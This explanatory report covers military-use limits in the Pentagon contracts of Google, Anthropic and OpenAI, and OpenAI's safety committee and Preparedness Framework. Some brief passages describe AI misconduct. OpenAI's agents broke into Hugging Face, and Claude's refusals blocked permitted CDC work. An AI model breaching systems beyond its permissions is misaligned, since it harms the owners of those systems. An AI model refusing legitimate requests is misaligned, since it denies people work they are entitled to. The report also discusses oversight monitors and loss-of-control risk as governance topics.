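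Readers can follow Google's progress only if it keeps reporting the same things. Google changed the layout and dropped most of the figures after a year, which made its progress difficult to follow. The reports therefore show what Google says its procedures are, but they give little evidence of whether those procedures ever change a launch. The next report will be a fair test because Google publicly held back Argon in September, as AFP reported, and so can't cite confidentiality if it leaves that decision out.

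## Limits on military use at Google, Anthropic and OpenAI

Google promised in 2018 not to build AI for weapons, but in 2026 it agreed to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused similar terms and lost its Pentagon contracts. OpenAI accepted them, but said it had still protected the limits Anthropic was defending. The companies' safety bodies had little visible influence on these decisions, though an ethics review may have led Google to withdraw from one weapons project.

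### Google from Project Maven to classified work

From the start, DeepMind's founders wanted to limit military use of its technology. In *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, Turner quotes Hassabis as saying that the 2014 sale agreement ruled out military and intelligence uses.

Google's company-wide limits came from a staff protest. In 2018 Google was working on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage for targeting. About 4,000 employees signed a petition against it, several resigned, and Google let the contract expire. The Next Web's *Google signed the Pentagon’s classified AI deal* puts the contract's value at a few million dollars, so Google gave up little revenue. The Pentagon still got its system, because Palantir, a data-analysis company, took over the work. Palantir's investment in Maven has since grown to $13 billion.

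Google then published its AI Principles, which listed applications it would not pursue, including weapons whose main purpose was to injure people and surveillance that violated "internationally accepted norms". A reviewer could use the list to turn down a project without weighing its benefits. The same year, Google dropped its bid for a $10 billion Pentagon contract. DeepMind, Hassabis and Jeff Dean also signed a public pledge not to support lethal autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a person deciding on each attack.

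Google returned to military work in stages. In December 2022 it won a share of a $9 billion Pentagon cloud contract. On 4 February 2025 it removed the bans on weapons and surveillance from its principles. The post announcing the change, co-written by Hassabis, cited global competition for leadership in AI. By December 2025 Gemini was running on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for unclassified AI work, and in March 2026 Google added agents for the Pentagon's three million staff.

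By then Pete Hegseth, the US defense secretary, had made it much harder for suppliers to keep any limits on military use. In January 2026 he instructed that within 180 days every Pentagon contract for AI services must allow "any lawful use", according to Lawfare, a publication on national security law. On 27 April more than 600 Google employees sent Pichai an open letter asking him to refuse all classified work. Within a day, news broke that Google had signed an agreement to do such work.

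Google confirmed the deal but did not publish the contract. The technology news site The Information reported the known wording, and The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon* summarises that report. Under the contract, Google has no right "to control or veto lawful Government operational decision-making". The contract also states that Gemini "should not be used for" mass surveillance inside the United States, or for autonomous weapons unless there is "appropriate human oversight and control".

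Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law and AI, thinks this wording signals that such uses would be unwelcome but has no legal force, so the Pentagon would not breach the contract by going ahead with them. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, added that "appropriate human oversight" does not necessarily require a person to intervene between the choice of a target and the order to fire.

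Google also agreed to help adjust its safety filters when the government asks. Bullock told Nolan (2026, *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*) that Google has to remove any filter that prevents the government from doing something lawful. This may matter more than Google's lack of a veto, because a filter can block requests that nobody at Google knows about.

The word "lawful" adds little protection. *On AI Red Lines in Defense Contracts* points out that only a few US statutes limit which weapons the military can use, and these cover weapons such as chemical and biological ones, not AI. Legal experts told Nolan that agencies can also lawfully buy people's data from commercial brokers and have an AI system combine it, which in practice amounts to mass surveillance.

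Google defends the contract as ordinary and responsible. A spokesperson told the Washington Examiner (*Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects*, 2026) that Google supports work such as logistics, translation, fleet maintenance and cybersecurity, and was providing access to its commercial models on standard industry terms. The spokesperson said Google still believed AI should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. In a memo to staff, Google said it "proudly" works with the military.

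Hassabis has argued that Google needs to work with governments so that democratic values prevail, and that it still asks whether a project's benefits substantially outweigh its harms. His claim that "nothing's changed" about the company's principles is hard to accept. Google may still weigh benefits and harms as it did in 2018, but back then it also ruled out some uses whatever their benefits.

### Anthropic's refusal and its two lawsuits

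Anthropic had no general objection to military work. US intelligence and defence agencies had used its model Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million (Judge Rita Lin, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). Anthropic allowed the Pentagon to use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. According to The Decoder, Claude also supported Maven when the military used it to select targets in the conflict with Iran. But Anthropic always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

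In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions as part of a plan to put Claude on GenAI.mil. Anthropic agreed to drop most of them, but not those on surveillance and autonomous warfare. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued in emails that AI enables forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He also argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, given how grave a mistake could be. The second argument is easier for a company to defend because it is a manufacturer's warning about the limits of its own product.

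On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, a category Congress created for adversaries who might sabotage military systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that the company is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential to it.

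Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March, relying on two laws. Anthropic therefore sued in two courts, which have reached opposite conclusions.

In San Francisco, Lin ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its criticism, and that Anthropic did not meet the legal definition of a supply chain risk. The government's only written rationale was a four-page memo, and the government had backed away from its central claim, that Anthropic could secretly access models already in use. The day after Hegseth signed the designation, the Pentagon's negotiator, Emil Michael, had written to Amodei that the two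 sides were "very close". Since Michael seemed to expect a contract, he probably did not believe that Anthropic was a saboteur.

An appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law, two to one. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported on 25 September that the majority thought the Pentagon had acted reasonably and had not retaliated. Judge Gregory Katsas warned that "overly constrained" models might shut down and cause military operations to fail. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the court found "ample support" for the designation. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented over whether Anthropic met the law's definition.

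The Pentagon can therefore keep Claude out of its contracts for now. Lin's ruling still blocks Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed as ongoing in mid-November. Anthropic argues that the appeals ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

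Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business. Its refusal is one of the few clear cases of a developer giving up a large contract to keep a safety limit, and it shows other companies and members of their review bodies how expensive refusing can be. But the government remained interested in Anthropic's technology. In April, while the two sides were in court, officials discussed working with Anthropic on its new model, Mythos, and news reports indicated that the National Security Agency had begun to deploy it.

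### OpenAI's contract and how the three compare

OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal on 27 February, the day of Trump's order. It accepted "all lawful use" but said the contract protected the same two red lines. Customers boycotted ChatGPT and at least one senior employee resigned. Nolan reports that Sam Altman apologised for the "sloppy and opportunistic" deal, and OpenAI renegotiated parts of it.

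Bullock thought OpenAI's contract did seem to guarantee that the Pentagon would not use its models for certain kinds of mass domestic surveillance. Google's contract has no such guarantee. But the government has room to interpret OpenAI's. Jessica Tillipman, an expert on procurement law at George Washington University, thought the revised wording was better but objected to the word "intentionally". An agency that targets a foreigner can also collect many Americans' messages, keep them and search them later, without counting any of this as surveillance of Americans.

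OpenAI also says it kept full control of its "safety stack", the filters and monitoring around the model. As described, this is the biggest practical difference from Google's deal. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, said that on the available evidence Google's deal was "strictly weaker".

| Term | Anthropic, until March 2026 | OpenAI, from February 2026 | Google, from April 2026 |
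|---|---|---|---|
| General permission | Many military uses, including offensive cyber operations | All lawful use | "Any lawful government purpose" |
| Mass surveillance of Americans | Prohibited | OpenAI says prohibited; the wording seems to cover only some kinds | "Should not", which lawyers consider non-binding |
| Autonomous weapons | Lethal autonomous warfare prohibited | OpenAI says its red line holds | "Should not" without "appropriate human oversight and control", also non-binding |
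| Safety filters | Limited monitoring, with no power to block a request | OpenAI says it keeps full control | Google adjusts them at the government's request |
| Latest known position | Pentagon cancelled the contracts; request for a rehearing pending in November | Amended after the backlash | Signed despite the staff letter |

All of these comparisons rest on incomplete texts. OpenAI has published only part of its contract, and Bullock warned that other clauses might undermine its assurances. Zvi noted in *A Tale of Three Contracts* that outsiders had no direct access to the wording of Anthropic's original contract. Lawfare adds that the type of contract matters, because some Pentagon agreements fall outside the standard procurement rules and the parties negotiate the limits and how to settle disputes. Unless outsiders know which type a company signed, they can't tell whether it could enforce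 a red line.

### What the internal bodies did

Google's ethics reviewers may have influenced its decision to leave a $100 million Pentagon contest. The contest sought technology that would turn a commander's spoken words, such as "left", into instructions for a swarm of autonomous drones. Google had advanced in the contest but told the government on 11 February 2026 that it was withdrawing, officially citing a lack of "resourcing". The Next Web reports that records reviewed by Bloomberg show the decision followed an internal ethics review.

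This does not prove that the reviewers caused the withdrawal, since Google may also have been short of engineers. But it is the best public evidence that a Google review can stop work the company had already begun. If the review did cause the withdrawal, Google had little reason to hide it, except that citing ethics may annoy a customer demanding "any lawful use". Google's explanation also means it gets no credit for the review and sets no precedent for the next one.

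No comparable public evidence shows whether Google's Responsibility and Safety Council reviewed the April contract, or what it advised. At Anthropic, Amodei negotiated with Michael himself, and the company's head of policy joined him at the meeting with Hegseth. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust may have supported him, but it has no role in Lin's account of the talks. It is also unclear whether OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee considered that company's deal before the announcement. A company's limits on military use seem to depend mainly on how much its chief executive is willing to lose to keep them.

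Employees were more visible than any council. About a thousand people eventually signed the letter to Pichai. The early signers included more than 20 directors and vice presidents, and about a third of all early signers asked to remain anonymous for fear of retaliation. More than 900 Google employees had earlier called on the company to support Anthropic's red lines. Dean and other Google and OpenAI staff, acting in a personal capacity, also backed Anthropic in a court brief.

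Google signed anyway, and its workers had less power than in 2018. Laura Nolan, a former employee who resigned over Maven, told the reporter, also named Nolan, that layoffs had weakened tech workers. She said Google had also shut down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network after Maven, which made it harder to organise. One DeepMind researcher said many colleagues did not know about the contract, because Google had never clearly told them. Google could also point out that OpenAI and xAI had already accepted similar terms, and it had seen what happened to Anthropic.

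At least two people left over the deal. Turner quit on 9 June. René Mayrhofer, a senior figure in Android security, also resigned. eWeek's *Google Security Leader Resigns, Says Company Has ‘Lost Its Moral Compass’* (2026) reports that he planned to stay until the end of August but immediately stopped any AI work that the Pentagon agreement could cover. Mayrhofer is a pacifist who objects to working for any military engaged in offensive war, so a better contract might not have kept him. Turner's objection was narrower, because he had written terms under which he thought Google could work with the military.

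### Turner's contract review body

Turner sent his 25-page proposal to Hassabis, who passed it to senior policy staff. By Turner's account, more junior staff looked at it initially, but the senior staff never gave him an evaluation, and Google signed a few weeks later. Google may have had reasons that Turner did not hear about. He later published a version for any company as *A red line and oversight Framework for government AI contracts*.

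The plan starts with two standards. The first bars a government from using the company's AI in a system that selects and attacks targets unless an identifiable person exercises judgment over each attack. Approving hundreds of recommendations too quickly to think about them does not count as judgment. This standard allows automatic defences against incoming missiles. The second bars a government from feeding bulk data into the AI to produce profiles or risk scores of people the government has no specific reason to investigate.

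Seven people would check contracts against these standards. At least four would come from AI research, two from teams that sell to or work with the public sector, and one from another field, such as the law of war. The chief scientist would appoint them for staggered terms, mostly of two years. They would spend at least a fifth of their working time on reviews and have at least four full-time staff, none of them in a job that depends on defence revenue.

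Suppose an army wants a model that ranks possible targets in drone video. The sales team sends the contract and the planned design to the body, which has ten business days to reach a finding and can take ten more. The body asks how many recommendations each officer would have to check in an hour, and what information the officer would see. If it finds that the officer could not exercise real judgment, it reports the contract as non-compliant to the chief scientist within two business days. The company can't sign until the chief scientist or chief executive either takes corrective action or explains in writing why the contract should go ahead.

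The body can't block the contract. If a majority still disagrees after reading the explanation, the case appears as an override in the yearly report to the company's AI staff. Five of the seven members could send a dispute about weapons to a board committee, but a dispute about profiling would need six. Employees on the project could ask whether leadership had overruled the body, and could then refuse to keep working on the project. A contract for translation or maintenance would go ahead at once and be checked afterwards.

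Abolishing the body, cutting its budget or leaving seats empty would each require 30 days' notice to the AI staff. Google, by contrast, could drop its 2018 list simply by publishing new principles.

The plan has clear weaknesses. The chief scientist could remove any member by giving the others a written explanation, and could override the body's findings. The public would see nothing, since the yearly report would stay inside the company and the detailed findings would be legally privileged. A chief executive willing to upset the staff could also override every finding. Turner accepts that the Pentagon would have refused his terms. Even so, the plan would have made Google decide, in front of at least its own AI staff, whether to walk away or overrule its reviewers.

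### Whether companies should decide

The best argument against all these limits is that AI companies are not democratically accountable. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can change the law or cut off funding, but neither can vote out the head of an AI company. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute (AFPI), which filed the only outside brief for the government in the Washington case, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argues that it cannot become embedded in military systems and keep "a private veto over lawful operations". Commanders have to know that a tool will work, and would be right to worry about a supplier that might change its mind during a battle.

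The government had some grounds for this worry. Michael testified that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders had suggested that the Pentagon could call them in real time to ask for an exception to a red line. No army could sensibly depend on calling a company for permission during an attack. A model's own refusals can also disrupt government work. In an earlier episode, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, was using the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its requests until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem.

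The argument is much weaker against limits that both sides know before they sign. Every supplier sells some things and not others, and a government that dislikes the terms can buy elsewhere. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Lin also accepted evidence, which the government did not rebut, that Anthropic could not alter or shut down a model after delivering it. Katsas's fear of a model that stops working is more plausible for refusals trained into the model, but the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new Claude model before they approve it.

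Congress has also set few rules for autonomous weapons and AI surveillance, so "any lawful use" mostly leaves the decision to the defense secretary. If Congress had set such rules, a company with stricter rules of its own would be substituting its judgment for the public's. Under Turner's plan, the company could retire either standard once Congress passed a binding law at least as strong, if the chief scientist and five of the seven reviewers agreed.

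None of this makes companies good guardians of the public interest. Google, for example, dropped its own ban on weapons after less than seven years. The democratic argument supports clear laws and terms stated in advance that a government is free to reject, but it does not justify punishing a supplier for refusing to sell.

### Reviewing uses the company cannot see

Google's reviewers could judge the drone contest because the Pentagon had described what it wanted to build. The April contract covers any lawful use of a general model, so they have no comparable purpose to judge. The same agreement could support a translator, a mechanic or an officer choosing targets. Applying Hassabis's test, whether the benefits substantially outweigh the harms, requires some idea of both. Google can estimate them from the kind of customer and the model's abilities, but it can't assess specific uses that it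 never learns about.

The most sensitive military networks are air-gapped, meaning they have no connection to the public internet. Google cannot see what users on such a network ask Gemini, what it answers or what they do with the answers. The employees made this the main argument of their letter. They wrote that harmful uses could occur "without our knowledge or the power to stop them", and concluded that Google should refuse all classified work. Such a refusal would also have kept Gemini out of classified work that few people would object to, such as translation or defending networks against hackers.

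Anthropic had the same problem, although its terms were far stricter. The US District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic's limits on the Pentagon were purely contractual. Anthropic could not enforce them by technical means or directly see how the Pentagon used Claude. A monitor in the government version gave each request a risk score, but Anthropic could not read the scores, and the monitor could not intervene. If the Pentagon had broken one of the limits, Anthropic would probably have found out only from a leak, a contractor or the news.

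Even asking questions about military use carried a risk. An Anthropic executive spoke to a Pentagon software supplier about the use of Claude in a military operation, and Michael cited this in his memo as a reason to treat the company as hostile. The record does not show whether the executive had moral, legal or technical concerns, and Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to the use. A review body that learns about a contract mainly through informal questions would run the same risk.

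OpenAI's arrangement could work better if the company really controls its safety stack inside the classified system. Software can refuse a request without anyone at OpenAI reading it, so in principle the company can enforce its limits without breaching secrecy. But a filter can assess only the request itself, and a harmless-looking question about a vehicle's location may be one step in an attack. Outsiders also can't check what OpenAI's filters block, or whether another clause obliges the company to change them.

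Turner's framework limits what the company delivers. Any work that might involve targeting or profiling has to run on a system that the company can monitor and suspend. An air-gapped network gets only a narrow model, such as one for translation, after researchers have removed as many of its other abilities as they can. The model's licence expires after a year. If a customer insists on "all lawful use", reviewers with security clearance must see the legal memos that justify the planned uses, and a neutral third party that both sides accept must verify compliance.

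These measures would give reviewers something concrete to examine, but each depends on the government's cooperation or on a technique that may fail. Users with access to a model's weights might restore the abilities that researchers removed, and Turner asks only that doing so take more effort than it is worth. Pentagon officials may refuse to share the legal memos or admit an auditor. The company would then have to turn down the contract or overrule its reviewers.

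Before a company signs a military agreement, its reviewers can test whether a model is reliable enough for a task, ask who will have access, and find out whether anyone independent will check how the military uses it. Amodei's case against autonomous weapons relied on this kind of evidence and did not require access to classified requests. Once an air-gapped system is in use under terms like Google's, the company's reviewers can examine almost nothing, and oversight falls to the military's own lawyers, inspectors and commanders, and to Congress.

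## OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, a committee of directors, can halt the release of a model even after the company's executives have approved it. Google has not disclosed any comparable power for its directors. OpenAI has promised two state attorneys general in writing that the committee will keep this power, and the committee's chair has testified that it has twice formally asked for a delay. But most of its members also sit on the board of the business they oversee. The committee has no known staff of its own and does not publish its decisions.

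### From the board crisis to a board committee

OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit, and the nonprofit's board still controlled the company when it dismissed Altman in November 2023. Co-founder Ilya Sutskever, one of the directors who removed him, later testified that he had been concerned about Altman's leadership for about a year. Mira Murati, a former chief technology officer, testified that Altman "undermined" her and did not always tell the truth, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Employees protested the dismissal, and Altman returned after five days.

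Two independent directors then resigned. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI, testified that she was worried because their replacements lacked "the same kind of safety experience", as The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported.

In May 2024 Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's Superalignment team, left the company. The team studied how to control AI systems much more capable than people. Leike accused OpenAI of neglecting "safety culture and processes" in favour of "shiny products", and said he had long disagreed with its leaders about priorities. OpenAI dissolved the team and moved the remaining members to other research groups. At the end of the year it also closed its AGI Readiness team. Rosie Campbell, who worked on that team, left because she saw no other job at OpenAI that would let her do the work she wanted to do.

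Within two weeks of dissolving Superalignment, OpenAI announced a Safety and Security Committee whose members included Altman, the company's chief executive. The committee would review OpenAI's safety practices but could only recommend changes. Fortune (2024) reported that it had 90 days to prepare recommendations for the full board, and that OpenAI was already training its next frontier model.

Altman left the committee in September 2024. Morris (2024), in *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI's new safety board*, thought OpenAI had removed him to address concerns about conflicts of interest. Zico Kolter, director of the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. The other members were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general; and Nicole Seligman, former general counsel of Sony.

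The committee also gained the authority to delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. According to OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), the committee would exercise this oversight "along with the full board". It had already reviewed the launch criteria and test results for o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. Company leaders would brief it on major releases, and it would meet regularly with safety and security staff.

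### The agreements with California and Delaware

OpenAI then tried to change its corporate structure, partly to make it easier to raise money. Its first plan would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is headquartered, reviewed the plan because they supervise charities. Under pressure from them, OpenAI kept the nonprofit in control.

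In October 2025 OpenAI's business became a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group PBC. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 percent of it, a stake then worth $130 billion, as Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) reported. More importantly for safety, the foundation kept the sole power to appoint the corporation's directors, and it can remove them.

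OpenAI signed a memorandum of understanding with the California Attorney General (2025) that sets out the committee's position in numbered paragraphs.

| Paragraph | What OpenAI agreed to | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | On safety and security issues, the corporation's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests | Which decisions count as safety and security issues |
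| 9 | The committee belongs to the foundation and has "an effective approval right" over the corporation's safety actions, by contract | The wording of that contract, which OpenAI has not published |
| 10 | The chair is not a director of the corporation but can attend all its board and committee meetings and see what its directors see | The chair has no vote there |
| 11 | The committee can require safeguards or halt a release, even if the risk thresholds would allow it | The foundation must give notice of changes to this authority, but the paragraph does not mention consent |
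| 13 | The corporation gives the foundation reasonable staff, technology and other resources without charge | How much the committee asks for |
| 14 | Within a year, at least one more director besides the chair will serve only on the foundation's board | Whether that director will join the committee |
| 17 | The corporation publishes a report on its progress toward the mission at least once a year | Whether the report will cover the committee's decisions |

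The Delaware terms are nearly the same. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists the commitments that Attorney General Kathy Jennings obtained in return for not objecting. These include the mission-only rule, the power to halt releases and Kolter's right to observe the corporation's board.

The mission-only rule is stricter than the usual duty of a public benefit corporation's directors, who weigh a public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. Suppose the committee wants to hold a model back for a month, and the delay would cost OpenAI a large contract. Under the rule, a director couldn't oppose the delay because of the lost money. But OpenAI's mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, and a director could still oppose the delay by arguing that OpenAI can only do this if it stays ahead of less careful rivals.

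Not For Private Gain, a group that opposed the restructuring, called the rule a "critical foundational requirement" in November 2025. Its enforcement depends on California and Delaware. Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of OpenAI's nonprofit, who are "all of humanity". Only California and OpenAI are parties to the memorandum, and a San Francisco court would settle any dispute between them.

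The committee could already delay a release, and Kolter has said that the agreements largely confirm its existing powers. But until October 2025, its authority depended mainly on a resolution the nonprofit's board passed in 2024. OpenAI now has to answer to a state if it weakens the committee, and it can't end the memorandum without California's written agreement.

### How a release goes through the Preparedness Framework

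Astra, an OpenAI model with strong hacking abilities, is an example of how the company applies its safety framework. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers the risk of severe harm from three kinds of dangerous ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

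Staff begin with automated tests. They give the model the best available tools and use a version that almost never refuses, because a skilled attacker might get around the refusals. OpenAI treats the results as a lower bound on the model's capabilities, since users may later find ways to make it perform better. The results go into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, a management council of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company.

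The group decides whether the model has reached a capability threshold, and can ask for a "deep dive" with outside experts or laboratory studies if the evidence is unclear. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a model that reaches the High threshold, and also during development if the model reaches the higher Critical threshold. If OpenAI has not specified safeguards strong enough for the Critical level, the framework requires it to "halt further development".

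On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. By 1 September, OpenAI had concluded that Astra was at that level, the first of its models to be placed there. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explained that, with the right tools and access, the model could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

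In August, OpenAI paused many of Astra's training and testing jobs until they met stricter security requirements, though jobs that already met them continued. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that the company also paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error. That run resumed on 28 August. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributed the stronger safeguards to the evidence about Astra and to the July breach in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face.

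These pauses probably delayed OpenAI's work and cost it money, so the framework had some effect. But OpenAI had also promised to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level. Not For Private Gain (2026) pointed out in its September audit of OpenAI's commitments that the company had classified Astra as Critical without first making that update. OpenAI had announced isolated test environments, better monitoring and stronger protection of the model's weights, and planned to revise the framework. Even if those measures were adequate, OpenAI chose them after it discovered the danger, so outsiders had no earlier standard to compare them with.

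Before OpenAI can release a model with dangerous abilities, staff write a second document, the Safeguards Report. It lists the ways the model could cause severe harm, the protection against each, how well that protection works and how much risk remains. The Safety Advisory Group can recommend release, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose better ones or a more limited release. It tries to make its recommendations as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible".

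Like Google, OpenAI can take rivals' less protected models into account, but it can lower its own requirements only if this doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also publicly acknowledge the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

OpenAI's leadership then makes the decision and can reject the staff group's recommendation, so the group, which has the most technical knowledge, can't stop a launch by itself. The board committee oversees the leadership's decision and can demand more safeguards or halt the release. Not For Private Gain's audit records no committee decision on Astra.

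The Preparedness Framework dates from April 2025, before the restructuring, so it describes the committee's role only as "oversight" and omits the power to halt a release that the attorneys general later secured. In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to meet new laws in California and Europe. The critics consider it weaker because it omits the promise to stop development at the Critical level and the Safety Advisory Group's responsibility for judging thresholds and safeguards. They fear that OpenAI will feel bound only by the version that carries legal penalties. OpenAI (2026) had already addressed this kind of concern, writing that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach and includes practices that go beyond the law.

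### The two delays

In November 2025 Kolter declined to say whether the committee had ever held up a release, citing the confidentiality of its proceedings (O'Brien, 2025, *The professor leading OpenAI’s safety panel*). Six months later he had to answer the question under oath in OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk's court case against the company for allegedly abandoning its charitable mission.

Kolter testified that there had been "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said the committee had also delayed models on many other occasions by asking for information or more data before its final review, and that nobody had pushed back when it used its authority. The jury sided with OpenAI, and Musk said he planned to appeal, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026).

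The testimony is better evidence than anything Google has disclosed about its councils, because it includes a number and was given under oath. It also partly counters a claim by Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen, who told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business.

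But the number is hard to interpret because, in his published remarks, Kolter does not identify the models, the dangers or the length of the delays. The committee may have waited two days for a missing test result or two months for a new safeguard. His testimony also helped OpenAI, which was defending itself against the claim that its business had overshadowed its nonprofit.

The lack of resistance may be a good sign if managers who expect difficult questions from the committee fix problems before the final review. The informal delays suggest that this sometimes happens. It could also mean that the committee has never asked for a major sacrifice. Nobody outside OpenAI knows what would happen if the committee wanted to stop an important launch and Altman wanted to go ahead. The 2023 crisis suggests that legal authority to make the final decision may not be enough to stop it.

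### Directors with two roles

Altman no longer sits on the committee, but he is still on the foundation's board, which the committee is part of. In early September 2026, all ten of the foundation's directors except Kolter were also directors of the corporation. D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman were therefore responsible for overseeing a business they also helped govern.

This overlap is defensible because directors who know the company's plans can raise concerns early. The mission-only rule also applies on both boards, so directors cannot legally put profit first on either. OpenAI promised California that directors would have annual training to help them keep their duties separate. The corporation's own chief compliance officer and outside lawyers give the training.

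Business ties are a bigger problem. Not For Private Gain counted six of the ten directors with commercial links to OpenAI or its market. D'Angelo is the clearest case on the committee, because Quora's chatbot platform, Poe, is a major OpenAI customer. He might lose business if OpenAI delayed its models or restricted them more tightly. Two directors who joined both boards in July, David Vélez and Robin Vince, run financial companies that use OpenAI's products.

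OpenAI agreed that most of the corporation's directors would be independent, but under the memorandum the corporation's board decides whether a relationship compromises a director's independence. Altman is the only director who is also an OpenAI manager, so the board meets a narrow definition of independence. The critics would apply a stricter test and call OpenAI "potentially noncompliant". A director's customer relationship with OpenAI is a good reason for the company to publish the standard it uses, though it does not prove that the director will vote for an early release.

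OpenAI appointed a more independent member on 9 September, when Paul Christiano joined the foundation's board and the committee. He founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies how to make advanced AI act in people's interests. From 2017 to 2021 he led alignment research at OpenAI, where he helped develop a now-standard method of training models on human feedback. He attends the corporation's board as a non-voting observer. OpenAI had until late October to have a second director who serves only on the foundation's board, and his appointment therefore seems to meet that requirement. If nobody else has joined or left, two of the committee's five members now have no seat on the corporation's board.

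In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) writes that he sees a meaningful risk that rapid progress will lead to an irreversible loss of control over AI in the very near term. He does not think the industry, including OpenAI, is on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level. He joined the board because he thought OpenAI could reduce the risk significantly, and he writes that his decision was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of the company's safety practices.

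Christiano also advises the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government body that evaluates frontier models. The OpenAI Foundation says that in that role he will stay out of all OpenAI matters and all model evaluations. This addresses the most obvious conflict of interest, but the government loses his help with evaluations. His expertise should make it harder for managers to mislead the committee about a technical risk. But he has only one vote, and OpenAI's earlier record with safety specialists is a reason to wait and see how much influence he gets.

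### Staff and public reporting

When California and OpenAI signed their agreement, Nathan Calvin of the policy nonprofit Encode was "cautiously optimistic", particularly if the committee could hire staff. He said the commitments might matter a great deal or be just "words on paper". Ten months later, Calvin co-signed Not For Private Gain's audit, which found no public evidence that anyone at the foundation worked full-time on overseeing the business. The foundation's known hires worked on grants and general operations, and it had no chief executive.

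OpenAI can reply that the committee can draw on the company's own experts. Kolter testified that about 200 people work on safety at OpenAI, and said some of them had taken over research from the Superalignment and AGI Readiness teams (Lopatto and Field, 2026). The agreement with California also lets the foundation's board decide what support the board reasonably needs if the corporation disagrees, so the committee could probably get staff if it insisted.

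Still, those 200 people work for the executives whose decisions the committee reviews. In the Three Lines Model, they belong to the first two lines, and the committee has no third line of its own. Even a few analysts working for the committee could check whether a briefing left out a failed test. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, seemed to see the foundation's role differently when he testified that the corporation is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization".

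Relying on company staff also leaves the committee exposed to reorganisations it may not control. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness Framework team in July, but OpenAI says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Employees do see the committee as a place to take complaints. After OpenAI fired them in October, Korbak, Wang and Balesni addressed their letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, to the committee, among others.

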